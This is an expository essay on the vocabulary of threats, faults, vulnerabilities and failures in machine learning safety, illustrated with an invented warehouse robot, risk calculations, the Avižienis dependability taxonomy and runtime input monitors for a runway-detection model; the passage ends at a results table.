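# Threats, vulnerabilities and faults in the safety of machine learning systems: intentional, accidental and natural sources

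## The basic terms and an example system

Machine learning is a way of building software in which a program's behaviour comes mostly from data and only partly from rules that a programmer wrote. Some accounts of machine learning safety sort the threats that can lead such software to do harm into three kinds. Intentional threats start from a person's aim to do harm, as in an attack. Accidental threats come from human action without that aim, such as a mistake in building or running the software. Natural threats come from processes without human action, such as dust, heat or bad weather disrupting the system.

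The terms in these accounts come from neighbouring branches of engineering, which define them differently. Dependability researchers study whether a system delivers service that people can justifiably trust, security specialists protect systems against attackers, and system safety engineers try to keep a system from harming whatever is around it. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) observed that writers on AI often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably, and warned that misused terms can give people a false sense of safety. This confusion could affect many classifications. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) cites a count by the research group MIT FutureTech of at least 74 frameworks for AI risk.

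### An invented warehouse robot

Suppose a company runs a wheeled robot in a warehouse where people also work. The robot carries crates from the shelves to a packing station at up to two metres per second. It has a camera on the front and two pieces of machine-learned software inside.

One of them is a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. This classifier takes a camera image and outputs either "person" or "no person". The company's engineers built it by supervised learning, in which every training example carries a label. The model learns the patterns that connect inputs to outputs (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*). In this example, staff labelled 40,000 photographs by hand, and an algorithm adjusted the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs mostly agreed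 with those labels. The company then deployed the classifier on the robot, where it works on new images that nobody has labelled. The European standards organisation ETSI (2025) notes that developers may retrain a deployed model on fresh data, including data from its users.

The other piece of software chooses the robot's routes. It is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it acts in an environment and learns from the results. The state is the agent's situation at a given moment. Here it includes the robot's position and speed, the crate's destination and the classifier's latest output. An action is a move the agent can make, such as turning left or stopping. The reward is a number that the designers assign to what happens, as a stand-in for how well the job is going. The agent gets 10 points for delivering a crate and loses 0.1 points per second and 2 points per emergency stop. A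 40-second delivery with one emergency stop therefore earns 10 − 4 − 2 = 4 points.

Training produces a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for each state. During training, the agent acts, the state changes and the agent receives a reward, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that have led to more total reward. The company trained the policy over millions of practice trips in a simulated warehouse, then copied it onto the real robot.

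(The word "agent" has a second common use, for systems built around language models. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) defines such an agent as a model plus a "harness", the surrounding software that calls tools, keeps track of state and schedules checks.)

Neither component has a written statement of the correct output for every possible input. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the data specify correct functioning for a machine-learned component, but always incompletely, because nobody can collect an example of every case.

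### From a dusty lens to a broken ankle

A film of dust settles on the robot's lens and dulls the colours in its images. A picker, a worker who takes goods off the shelves, is kneeling in aisle 7. Nearly everyone in the training photographs wore a bright orange vest, so the classifier depends heavily on orange to recognise people. It outputs "no person". The route software records the aisle as empty, and the robot keeps going and breaks the picker's ankle.

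The harm is the broken ankle. Harm can also be much milder than that: the textbook chapter *Safety* includes stress, financial loss and pollution.

A fault is the cause, inside or outside a system, of a wrong state in that system. Here the fault is the film of dust. The wrong state is called an error, in this case the record that aisle 7 is empty. A failure is a departure of the system's delivered behaviour from correct behaviour, which happens here when the robot drives on instead of stopping. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of machines that combine computing with sensors and motors, defines the terms in nearly the same way. It defines a fault as a deviation in a signal, an error as the resulting deviation in the system's estimate of its state, and a failure as the breach of a condition that safety or the mission depends on.

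These terms are kept separate because each event can occur without the next. If the robot had also had a laser scanner that could override the camera, it would have stopped even though the record was still wrong, so there would have been an error but no failure. If the picker had jumped clear, the failure would have caused no harm. The same distinctions apply to software that doesn't act on the physical world. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a badly formed tool call may be an error that the agent recovers from, whereas an unauthorised disclosure of information is a safety failure however good the agent's final answer is.

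A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a cause produce harm or makes harm more likely. Here it is the classifier's dependence on orange, which had been present since training without hurting anybody. Real classifiers have had similar weaknesses. The National Academies describe one that was meant to tell bears from dogs but relied on snow in the background as evidence for bears.

A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, regardless of who or what caused it. Here, the hazard is that the robot moves at speed through an aisle where people work while it cannot detect them. *Safety* gives a similar example, a delivery robot that goes too fast along a pavement while not recognising pedestrians. The chapter says that such a condition is necessary but not sufficient for an accident, and that a wrong prediction, a bug in the speed controller or broken brakes could each produce it. It also treats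 safety as a property of whole systems, so a model on its own cannot be unsafe. The warehouse classifier would make the same mistakes if it sorted old photographs on an office computer, but it would not injure anyone.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Suppose the robot gets into the hazardous condition on one trip in 100, and a collision follows on one in 500 of those occasions. The chance of a collision is then 0.01 × 0.002 = 0.00002 per trip, or one in 50,000. At a thousand trips a day, the company should expect a collision about every 50 days. Whether that is acceptable depends on the severity, because a robot moving at walking pace or less might only bruise someone where a faster one would break a bone. Engineers often use rougher figures. In one example, Khlaaf rates a language model's biased outputs as "critical" in severity and "occasional" in likelihood, which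 means between one in a thousand and one in ten.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, break risk up another way:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the factors interact. Slowing the robot down reduces the hazard, keeping people out of its aisles reduces their exposure, and steel-capped boots reduce their vulnerability. Hendrycks and Mazeika use "vulnerability" to mean susceptibility to damage of any kind, so the term covers an unprotected foot as well as a weakness in the software.

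The meanings of "fault", "error" and "failure" are even less settled, since even their order changes from one field to another. Khlaaf follows an international vocabulary standard in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the form that the error takes in the software. The error therefore comes first, as when an engineer makes a mistake (the error) that leaves a bug in the code (the fault). Reliability engineers may put the failure before the fault. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a failure is the event in which a part stops being able to do its job, and a fault is the state of being unable to do it. If the robot's motor burns out, the burnout is the failure, and the motor's inability to run afterwards is the fault.

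### Altered inputs and changed conditions

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a prankster might print a pattern on a jacket that makes the warehouse classifier output "no person" for whoever wears it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) mentions known cases in which altered images led classifiers to label stop signs as speed limit signs.

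Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. For example, when the pickers wear grey coats over their orange vests in winter, the classifier starts to miss them. The National Academies trace distribution shift to three causes: training data that cover the working conditions poorly, training data from simulations, and changes in the world that make rare cases common.

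### Taxonomies and ontologies

A taxonomy sorts things into kinds using only the relation "is a". An ontology explicitly describes the kinds of thing in a domain and the other relations between them. Vonderhaar and colleagues illustrate the difference with fire engines. A taxonomy can record that a conventional fire engine *is a* fire truck, but not that it *has* a ladder. An ontology records both facts, each as a triple of subject, relation and object.

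ETSI applies the idea to attacks on computer systems. In its taxonomy, forgery is a kind of manipulation, and manipulation is a kind of threat. This tree can't easily show that an attacker often has to intercept data before impersonating somebody, because interception and impersonation are on different branches and neither is a kind of the other. ETSI's ontology adds links such as "threat agent enacts threat", which can also be read in reverse as "threat is enacted by threat agent".

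In the warehouse example, a taxonomy could class the dust as "natural" and the printed jacket as "intentional", but it could not record that the dust *causes* the wrong entry for aisle 7, or that the dependence on orange *facilitates* the collision. A cause brings an event about, whereas something that facilitates an event makes it more likely. *Beyond Words* (2024), a study of language models in security risk analysis, interprets "facilitates" in this way, with vulnerabilities raising the probability that a threat will occur.

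Suppose that with a dusty lens, the classifier misses one kneeling person in five, while another classifier that relies on body shape misses one in 200 with the same dusty lens. The weakness then makes a miss 40 times as likely. With a clean lens, the weakness may have no effect for months. The company can therefore consider two separate repairs, cleaning the lens and retraining the classifier, but it can only tell what each would fix if someone has recorded how the dust, the weakness and the collision are related.

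Building an ontology also requires deciding what sort of thing each term refers to. The Common Ontology of Values and Risk, which *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) uses as its foundation, has "threat events" that can cause "loss events". It separates both from the vulnerabilities of objects and from surrounding conditions, such as a snowstorm that a driver has to get through. Risk in this ontology is also relative to a party, so one party's threat event may be another's opportunity. For example, a robot that breaks down every week causes losses for the warehouse but provides regular work for the repair firm.

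### Usages of "threat"

"Threat" could refer to almost any part of the accident in aisle 7, depending on the definition. In one definition from machine learning safety, a threat is a negative event that a vulnerability facilitates and a fault causes, so the collision would be the threat. Dependability researchers, including Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, use the word for faults, errors and failures.

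Many security specialists call something a threat only if it involves an attacker. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a threat as a hazard with intent to exploit a vulnerability, which includes the prankster's jacket but not the dust. Other papers make the same distinction in different terms. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) separates safety hazards, such as natural disturbances, from security hazards, which deliberately exploit a system's weaknesses, and *Physical AI* (2026) assigns physical risk to safety and deliberate compromise to security. But security usage varies, and the definition that *Beyond Words* takes from a national security authority covers both accidental and deliberate compromise.

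System safety engineers mostly start from hazards. Khlaaf places "threat" in the security domain and adds that a threat can lead to a hazard or count as one. Researchers who build monitors for machine-learned components use a narrower term, "data threats". *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) defines these as inputs that could make a model fail. By that definition, the dusty image was the threat in aisle 7.

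## A threat as an event with a cause and a weakness

The definition that makes the collision in aisle 7 a threat requires a negative event, a fault that causes it, and a vulnerability that facilitates it. The event and the vulnerability appear in older definitions from computer security. Encyclopedia's *Threat (Computer)* (2022) defines a threat as "a potential negative action or event facilitated by a vulnerability". Miessler (2016), in *The Difference Between Threats, Threat Actors, Vulnerabilities, and Risks*, defines it as a negative event that can use a vulnerability or become more dangerous because of one. Neither mentions a fault, a term from dependability research, and it is unclear who first added it to the definition.

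### Taking one part away

If the robot's lens is clean and every picker wears an orange vest, the classifier detects them all, even though it depends on the color orange. The company then has a vulnerability but no threat, and a manager who judged the robot by its accident record would think it was safe.

Now suppose that dust covers the lens, but the classifier relies on body shape. The faded colours have little effect on it, so it still outputs "person" and the robot stops. The fault causes no harm. In SP 800-30, its 2002 guide to managing risk in computer systems, the US standards agency NIST gives the general rule that a source of trouble presents no risk if it has no vulnerability to act on.

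The dust and the dependence on orange can also be present without the event occurring. If aisle 7 is empty, the classifier correctly outputs "no person".

In practice, the vulnerability part rarely rules anything out, because an analyst can nearly always find a weakness after the fact. If a forklift rams the robot into a picker, an analyst could count the robot's inability to withstand the collision as a vulnerability. *Beyond Words* adopts its definitions from the Italian security authority, which counts a "lack of adequate controls" as a vulnerability, and after any accident somebody can name a control that would have prevented it. I think of this part as closer to an instruction to look for something fixable than to a test.

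### Causing and facilitating

Both the dust and the dependence on orange were necessary for the accident, since without either of them the robot would probably have stopped. They differ in how they contributed. The dust was a change, which altered what the robot recorded that day. The dependence on orange was a standing condition, and it altered how likely a dusty image was to end in a miss. If E is the missed picker, F the fault and V the vulnerability, then V facilitates E when

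P(E | F and V) > P(E | F without V)

where the vertical bar means "given that". With the miss rates assumed earlier for a dusty lens, the left side is one in five and the right side is one in 200.

The right side isn't zero, which is a reason to prefer "facilitates" to stronger verbs. A more recent encyclopedia entry, *Threat (computer security)*, uses "enabled by a vulnerability", which suggests that the event could not happen without one. That fits a burglar and an unlocked door better than it fits a classifier, because even a well-trained classifier makes some mistakes that nobody can trace to a particular weakness.

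### One missed picker in three classes

The intentional, accidental and natural classes depend only on how a threat starts: with an aim to do harm, with human action without that aim, or with no human action at all. The outcome plays no part in this, so a single kind of event can belong to any class. Here are three ways in which the robot could fail to detect a picker in front of it:

| Class | Threat source | Fault | Vulnerability |
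|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | A dismissed employee who wants the robot to hit someone | A printed pattern on a picker's jacket | The classifier gives too much weight to small patches of texture |
| Accidental | A tired member of staff who labels photographs | 300 photographs of kneeling people with the label "no person" | Nobody checks a sample of the labels |
| Natural | Low winter sun | Glare that washes out the image | The training photographs contain almost no glare |

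The picker's injury could be the same in all three cases, but the accidents would differ in when and where they happen. Glare returns on sunny winter afternoons and affects only robots that face the windows. The bad labels affect every robot that runs a copy of the classifier, at every hour of the day. The pattern works wherever the employee manages to put it.

The accidental row is the hardest to fill in because the labelling mistake happened months before the accident and left no trace in the camera image. One could reasonably say that the wrong labels caused the vulnerability, which is the classifier's failure to recognise kneeling people. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) separates such cases by timing. Label noise and inadequate testing are "offline threats", which arise during development, while adverse inputs during operation are "runtime threats".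 Under this division, the glare and the printed pattern are both runtime threats, and the bad labels are an offline threat.

The thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists design flaws, environmental factors and adversarial agents as possible origins of risk for reinforcement learning agents like the one that plans the robot's routes. These match the three classes fairly well, assuming the design flaws are mistakes.

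### The classes in security glossaries

Security specialists sorted threats by source well before machine learning became common. *Internet Security Glossary* (Shirey, 2000), published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, used only two classes. Intentional threats came from an intelligent attacker, such as a lone cracker or a criminal organisation. All other threats were accidental, including computer malfunctions and "acts of God" such as earthquakes and tornadoes, so low sun would have been an accidental threat.

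Shirey did keep nature separate at a more detailed level, where the glossary has different entries for human error, hardware or software error, and natural disaster. Human error can disclose secrets as well as disrupt a system, whereas natural disasters appear only under disruption, for example when lightning causes a power surge that alters data. The revised edition, *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), kept the same two classes.

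NIST's 2002 guide divided threat sources into natural, human and environmental groups. The natural group contained floods, earthquakes, avalanches and electrical storms. The human group contained both unintentional acts, such as entering the wrong data, and deliberate ones, such as network attacks. The environmental group contained long power failures, pollution, chemicals and leaks. Splitting the human group in two and merging the other groups gives roughly the intentional, accidental and natural classes. The merger is awkward, though, because environmental threats can come from things that people installed and perhaps should have replaced. In one of the guide's examples, a computer system in a desert is unlikely to suffer a natural flood, but a burst pipe could still flood the room.

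The 2002 guide also has a broader idea of a deliberate attack than the three-way classification, in which intentional threats require an aim to do harm. The guide includes a programmer who writes a Trojan horse (a program with a hidden function) to bypass security and "get the job done", and it calls this attack benign. The three-way classification would treat that programmer as an accidental source.

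The 2008 edition of ISO/IEC 27005, an international standard on managing information security risk, separates the type of a threat from its origin. Types include fire, theft of media and equipment failure, and origins include deliberate, accidental and environmental ones. A type can have more than one origin. For example, an arsonist, a careless smoker or a lightning strike could each start a fire. This closely resembles the table above, where one kind of event has three possible sources.

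In 2012 NIST replaced its guide with the *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, which has separate appendices for threat sources, threat events and vulnerabilities. These match the three-part definition, with sources in place of faults. The four types of source are adversarial, accidental, structural and environmental. According to the summary by Rolling Thunder Security, accidental sources are authorised users who make mistakes, while structural sources are failures of equipment, software or environmental controls, such as ageing hardware.

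The 2012 list no longer has a separate "natural" class. ICANN's *NIST SP800-30 Risk Assessment Methodology*, an outline of the guide, describes environmental sources as natural disasters and failures of critical infrastructure that the organisation depends on but does not control. A power cut therefore belongs in the same class as a hurricane, even if a digger driver caused it by accident. *Threat (computer security)* comes closest to the three classes used in machine learning safety, since its list of threat agents includes people acting intentionally, people acting unintentionally, and nature.

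### How often glare leads to a miss

The three-part definition can help a company to estimate how often an event will happen. Suppose that glare reaches the robot's camera in 2% of its working hours. In 5% of those hours, the glare is strong enough that the classifier would miss a person. Somebody is in the robot's path in 10% of hours. If each condition lasts for the whole hour, the share of hours with a missed person is

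0.02 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.0001

or one hour in 10,000. A robot that works 5,000 hours a year would miss somebody about once every two years, and a fleet of 20 such robots would do so about ten times a year.

The company then retrains the classifier on photographs with glare, which cuts the miss rate from 5% to 0.5%:

0.02 × 0.005 × 0.10 = 0.00001

That is one hour in 100,000. If the company had instead hung blinds that halved the hours of glare, the result would have been one in 20,000. The 2% describes the fault, and the 5% describes the vulnerability. The 10% is people's exposure to the robot. The three-part definition has no term for exposure, even though keeping people out of the aisle would also lower the result.

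Analysts who use the FAIR risk model make a similar calculation. The FAIR Institute's *Who (or What) Is Really a "Cyber Threat"* explains that they estimate how many times a year a threat will act against an asset, such as a hurricane against a processing plant. Vulnerability is the percentage of those occasions that end in a loss. FAIR uses "threat event" to mean the attempt or the approaching storm, not the damage, so in the warehouse the threat event would be the glare.

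The multiplication depends on an assumption about independence. The 5% already refers only to hours with glare, so the company can multiply it by 2% without assuming anything further. But the 10% is an average over all hours. The calculation applies it to the particular hours in which glare is blinding the classifier, and this is correct only if

P(person in path | glare and classifier blinded) = P(person in path)

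This assumption could easily be false. If the sun is low during the afternoon shift change, when somebody is in the robot's path 40% of the time, the true figure is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0004, or one hour in 2,500, which is four times the original estimate. An attacker breaks the assumption on purpose by choosing a moment when somebody is in the way.

A repair can also change the other numbers. If the company trusts the retrained classifier enough to let more people walk through the robot's aisles, the 10% will rise and cancel some of the improvement.

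### One vocabulary and separate repairs

The best argument for the three-part definition is that it puts attacks, mistakes and natural disturbances in one list. In many companies, security staff would investigate the printed jacket, engineers the labels, and building managers the sun, and each group might overlook a fix that works for all three problems. For example, a laser scanner that stops the robot for any solid object would have protected the picker in every row of the table.

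In an example from NIST's 2002 guide, a data centre uses water sprinklers to put out fires but has no tarpaulins to protect its hardware from the water. The guide pairs this weakness with two sources, fire and negligent people, because either could set off the sprinklers. Tarpaulins would protect the hardware in both cases, so the data centre can decide to buy them without knowing which source is more likely.

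Different fields can use a common list without merging. *Physical AI* lists sensing, control and timing failures alongside deliberate attacks as origins of risk, but keeps safety and security separate.

Another advantage of the definition is that each part corresponds to a different kind of repair. The company could clean the lens to remove the fault, retrain the classifier to reduce the vulnerability, or lower the robot's speed limit to make the event less harmful. *RL-STPA* (2026), a method of hazard analysis for reinforcement learning, leads to a similar division. Analysts disturb a system by blocking up to half its field of view, delaying its actuators by up to five time steps, or adding fog and winds of up to 40 miles per hour. They then derive changes to the agent's training and operating limits within which it performs safely. If an aircraft's landings are sensitive to wind, engineers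 might add more wind to the training scenarios. The operating limits keep the system away from the fault, and the extra training reduces the vulnerability.

Separating causes from events also lets a few labels describe many cases. *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, describes each unsafe run by the source of the risk, the way the agent failed and the real-world harm. It has 8 categories of source, 14 of failure and 10 of harm, so 32 labels allow 1,120 combinations. However, it has no separate dimension for standing weaknesses. "Internal logic and failures" is one of its families of risk source, so a flaw inside the agent is in the same dimension as a malicious message from outside.

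### Possibilities and events

One objection to the definition is that many glossaries define a threat as a possibility, not an event. In 2007, Shirey defined it as a potential for a violation of security, and told writers of internet standards documents to use "threat action" for an event that has already happened. NIST defined it in 2002 as the potential for a threat source to exercise a vulnerability. *Beyond Words* gives the example of a login system that relies on an outside company's software, where the threat of identity theft is always present even if no theft ever occurs. By these definitions, the collision in aisle 7 realised a threat that had existed since the day the company installed the robot.

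"Event" should mean a kind of event that could happen, such as "the robot misses a picker because of glare". If only actual events counted as threats, a new warehouse would have none until its first accident, and a list of threats would be no use for preventing anything. Encyclopedia's definition includes possible events by using the word "potential". So does a NATO definition quoted by Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, in which a threat is any event with the potential to disrupt or destroy critical infrastructure. The glare calculation already works this way, since it gives the rate of a kind of event and doesn't need an accident to have happened.

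The repair won't stop misunderstandings between organisations. One definition in NIST's online glossary covers both a circumstance or event that could do harm and the potential for a threat source to exploit a vulnerability. Other definitions there describe a threat as a potential cause of an unwanted incident, or as the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event. In the glare example, "the threat" could therefore be the sun, the missed picker, the standing possibility of a miss, or the figure of one hour in 10,000. Two companies merging their threat lists would first have to find out which of these each had counted.

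### Attackers and storms as faults

Calling an attacker or a solar storm a fault also seems odd, because in ordinary speech a fault is something wrong with a thing, and a solar storm doesn't mean that something is wrong with the sun. Some recent work on AI agents uses the word in this narrower sense. In *StepSafe* (2026), the fault is a mistake in the process and the failure is the safety condition that this mistake breaks. The dismissed employee's attack in the warehouse example would not be a fault in this sense, because he made no mistake and achieved what he wanted.

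Part of the answer is to separate the threat source from the fault. The employee and the sun are sources. The faults are the pattern and the glare that reach the camera, and it is less strange to call a corrupted signal a fault. There is some precedent for this in dependability research, where Dario and colleagues use the category "interaction faults" for input data from outside the conditions a system was designed for. Whether the glare is a fault may therefore depend on the specification that the company wrote before it built the robot. If the specification says "indoor lighting, no direct sun", the glare is an interaction fault. If it allows direct sun, the glare is a normal working condition, and the fault must be somewhere in the classifier or its development.

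*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) poses a harder problem because it reverses these roles. In this model, insufficiencies in the machine-learned component cause the wrong outputs, and certain inputs only reveal those insufficiencies. The lack of glare in the training photographs would then have partly caused the system to miss the picker, and the sun would only have triggered the miss.

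Since the accident needed both, the facts don't determine which one should be called the cause. People tend to choose the one they can do something about. The engineers can't control the sunlight, so they will blame the training data, whereas the building manager can hang blinds and may well blame the glare.

A company could adopt a convention, such as treating whatever changed on the day of the accident as the fault. This works for dust, glare and printed jackets, but not for the labelling mistake, because the only change that day was that a picker knelt down, which isn't really a fault. Dependability researchers avoid this problem by counting a vulnerability as one kind of fault.

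## The dependability view: threats are faults, errors and failures

Counting a vulnerability as a kind of fault is part of a larger scheme that Avižienis and colleagues published in 2004. Work on it began in 1980, when two professional bodies formed a joint committee on the terminology of fault-tolerant computing. A 1992 book added malicious faults, and the 2004 paper put dependability and security under one vocabulary, in which "threats" is the collective name for faults, errors and failures. Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, call the 2004 paper's fault model highly influential in the literature on dependable systems.

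### How a failure becomes the next fault

A system delivers a service to its users, who may be people or other systems. "Error" and "failure" mean much the same here as they did for the accident in aisle 7. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, and "adjudged" means that somebody has to decide what the fault was.

A fault may be dormant for years until some input activates it. This accounts for the mislabelled photographs of kneeling people, which were hard to fit into the three-part definition. The photographs left a dormant fault in the classifier, and a picker kneeling down is enough to activate it.

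An error can also disappear before it does damage. If the classifier outputs "person" for the camera's next image, the robot may overwrite the record that aisle 7 is empty before acting on it. Spare parts and backup checks can stop an error too, even if nobody designed them for that purpose.

The three terms form a chain because the failure of one component is a fault for whatever depends on it. The classifier fails when it outputs "no person" for a kneeling picker. That output is an external fault for the route software, where it produces an error, the record of an empty aisle. The robot then fails by driving on. Its failure is in turn a fault for the warehouse as a whole, which might lead to late orders.

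So an analyst has to choose which system to analyse before calling something a fault. The same event can be a failure to the firm that supplied the classifier and a fault to the robot's builders, and both would be using the terms correctly.

### Eight viewpoints on a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. *Threats to dependability*, a set of lecture slides based on their paper, lists the values. The table applies these viewpoints to the three causes of a missed picker from the previous section.

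| Viewpoint | Two values | Printed jacket | Flaw left by wrong labels | Glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation | Development or operational | Operational | Development | Operational |
| System boundary | Internal or external | External | Internal | External |
| Cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made | Natural |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software | Hardware |
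| Objective | Malicious or nonmalicious | Malicious | Nonmalicious | None |
| Intent | Deliberate or nondeliberate | Not applied | Nondeliberate | None |
| Capability | Accidental or incompetence | Not applied | Accidental | None |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Transient | Permanent | Transient |

The jacket and the labels are classed as software because software includes data here. The glare is classed as hardware because the 2004 paper defines all natural faults as hardware faults. That class is a poor fit, since the camera works perfectly, and the closest item on the paper's list is noise on an input line.

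Objective is about whether someone wanted to cause harm, while intent is about whether someone chose the action that turned out to be a fault. If the company leaves out a laser scanner to save money, its decision is deliberate but nonmalicious. The paper calls such faults bad decisions, to distinguish them from mistakes, and says that people often recognise them as faults only after a failure.

Avižienis and colleagues added the capability viewpoint in 2004 because some harmful mistakes come from people, or whole organisations, that lack the competence for the job, and they didn't want to hide this by calling such mistakes accidents. They expected that a board of inquiry or a court would often have to decide whether a mistake was accidental or due to incompetence. The table therefore classes the tired employee's mistake as accidental on the assumption that the employee knew how to label photographs.

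### From 256 combinations to 31

Eight viewpoints with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The paper lists 31 of them as likely, and readers can retrace the reduction using its numbering of the classes.

Cause, objective, intent and capability have 16 possible combinations, but only six make sense: natural faults, malicious faults and four kinds of nonmalicious fault (a mistake or a bad decision, through accident or incompetence). The other four viewpoints have 16 combinations, so there are 6 × 16 = 96 in total.

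Treating development faults as internal and permanent, and natural faults as hardware faults, reduces the number of classes further. This leaves 10 human-made classes of development fault, because each of the five human-made kinds can affect hardware or software, and one natural class, production defects.

For faults that arise in use, the scheme treats everything human-made as external. That gives 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 classes, since each kind can affect hardware or software and can be permanent or transient. Natural faults in use add four, being internal or external and permanent or transient. The total is

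10 + 1 + 20 + 4 = 35

The published list is four classes shorter because it has three classes, not the calculated four, for each of hardware mistakes, hardware bad decisions, software mistakes and software bad decisions during use. The number 31 therefore depends partly on a judgement about what is likely, and according to the paper, people may identify more combinations later.

The 31 classes consist of 5 natural ones, 6 malicious ones, 10 kinds of mistake and 10 kinds of bad decision. The paper also arranges them in three groups:

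- development faults (11 classes), which arise while people build or modify the system;
- physical faults (18 classes), which affect hardware;
- interaction faults (18 classes), which come from outside the system during use.

These add up to 47 because 16 classes belong to two groups. Six are both development and physical faults, such as a defective chip from the factory. Ten are both physical and interaction faults. The paper's examples include an attacker who heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to get past its security software.

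Modifying a system after delivery counts as development in this scheme. If the warehouse company retrains its classifier every month, a bad batch of labels in the third year is still a development fault.

### The three-part definition in these terms

Avižienis and colleagues define a vulnerability as an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. In aisle 7, the dependence on orange was the internal fault and the dust was the external one. The dependability scheme distinguishes them by location, whereas the three-part definition distinguishes them by role, since the dust caused the event and the dependence on orange facilitated it. The dependability scheme calls the "negative event" a failure. It also counts faults, errors and failures all as threats, so the dust, the dependence on orange and the resulting failure are each a threat.

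This is useful in practice because each fault gets its own classification. The paper's example is an exploit, a script that takes advantage of a weakness in software. Running the script is a malicious, external fault during use. The weakness is typically a programmer's mistake, such as a missing check on the length of an input, which makes it a nonmalicious, internal fault from development. Calling the whole attack "intentional" would leave out the programmer's mistake.

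The paper is less consistent about whether an external fault always needs a vulnerability. It first says that a vulnerability must already be present, calling this "necessary", but later says that interaction faults "usually" need one. The weaker wording is more useful, because under the stronger one any damage would prove that a vulnerability existed, as in the example of the forklift that rams the robot.

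The 31 classes can be sorted into 6 intentional, 20 accidental and 5 natural threats. The accidental group includes both a slip by a competent technician and a board's decision to cut costs.

The three labels also come from different viewpoints. "Natural" is a value of cause, and "accidental" is a value of capability. "Intentional" is a value of objective rather than intent, because it requires an aim to do harm. The programmer with the benign Trojan horse therefore counts as an accidental source.

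The three-way classification gives every threat source exactly one label and is easier to remember than 31 classes, but it omits the viewpoints that often determine which repair is needed. For example, *Threats to dependability* recommends an extra battery against short power cuts and a spare component against permanent faults. An engineer who knows only that a fault is natural can't choose between them.

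### Insufficiencies in place of faults

Programmers usually find a fault by comparing a program with its specification. This is harder with the warehouse classifier, which has training data instead of a full specification. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Simon Burton adapted the 2004 chain to this situation, extending an informal version from a chapter by Burton, Hellert and colleagues.

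Burton's chain starts with limitations in the training data or in the model's design. These cause an insufficiency in the trained model, such as an inability to generalise to kneeling people. A triggering condition in the input exposes the insufficiency, and the model gives a wrong output. Other software can then catch the wrong output, for example by checking that people don't vanish between one image and the next. If that software doesn't compensate, the system fails. The chain excludes faults in the computer that runs the model, which Burton leaves to existing safety standards.

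The missing specification reappears as a contract. For every input i,

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

where A(i) means that the input meets the assumptions about working conditions, M(i) is the system's output and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. For the robot, A might be "indoor lighting, no direct sun", and G might be "any person within five metres is detected". Nobody can prove this for every possible image, so Burton replaces it with an acceptable rate. Among inputs that meet the assumptions, the probability of meeting the guarantee must be at least some value AC.

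In practice, engineers estimate this from a test. Suppose that AC is 0.99 and the company relaxes A to allow direct sun. The system breaks its guarantee on 40 of 10,000 test images, a rate of 0.004, so it passes with 0.996. However, 30 of the 40 failures came from the 200 images with glare. In winter, glare affects 20% of images, and the expected failure rate becomes

0.20 × (30/200) + 0.80 × (10/9,800) ≈ 0.031

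The classifier now fails its contract, although nothing in it has changed. Burton warns that nobody can fully characterise a complex system's input distribution, so any measured failure rate is an approximation.

An average also doesn't show when the errors happen. Later software can filter out an occasional missed frame much more easily than twenty in a row. Burton's example requirement for a pedestrian detector is therefore a correct detection within any sequence of N images, where N depends on the application.

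### Data threats in landing images

Dario and colleagues connect the 2004 fault groups to something that a monitor can check while a model is running. Their "data threats", inputs with the potential to make a model fail, are projections of certain faults onto the input. They divide them into three kinds:

- Inputs from outside the conditions that the designers specified. These usually correspond to interaction faults.
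- Inputs from within those conditions that differ from the training data. Gaps in the training data, a limitation of development, can make the model fragile on them.
- Inputs that resemble the training data but still make the model fail. The cause may be a development fault, a physical fault or a subtle interaction fault such as an adversarial example, and the researchers say that people can rarely find out which.

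They tested one monitor of each kind on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The first compared the aircraft's position and angle with a permitted approach path. The second measured each image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are) and number of edges, and rejected extreme values. The third checked the numbers the model computes near its output and rejected patterns unlike those of the model's correct detections in training.

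The training set contained 12,212 synthetic images, and a third or so of them turned out to break the designers' own conditions. The team removed those, leaving 7,868 images of 27 runways for training and validation. The test set had 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as wrong if the model missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. All figures are percentages of the whole test set:

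| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Correct images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Specified conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Image properties | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model's internal numbers | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

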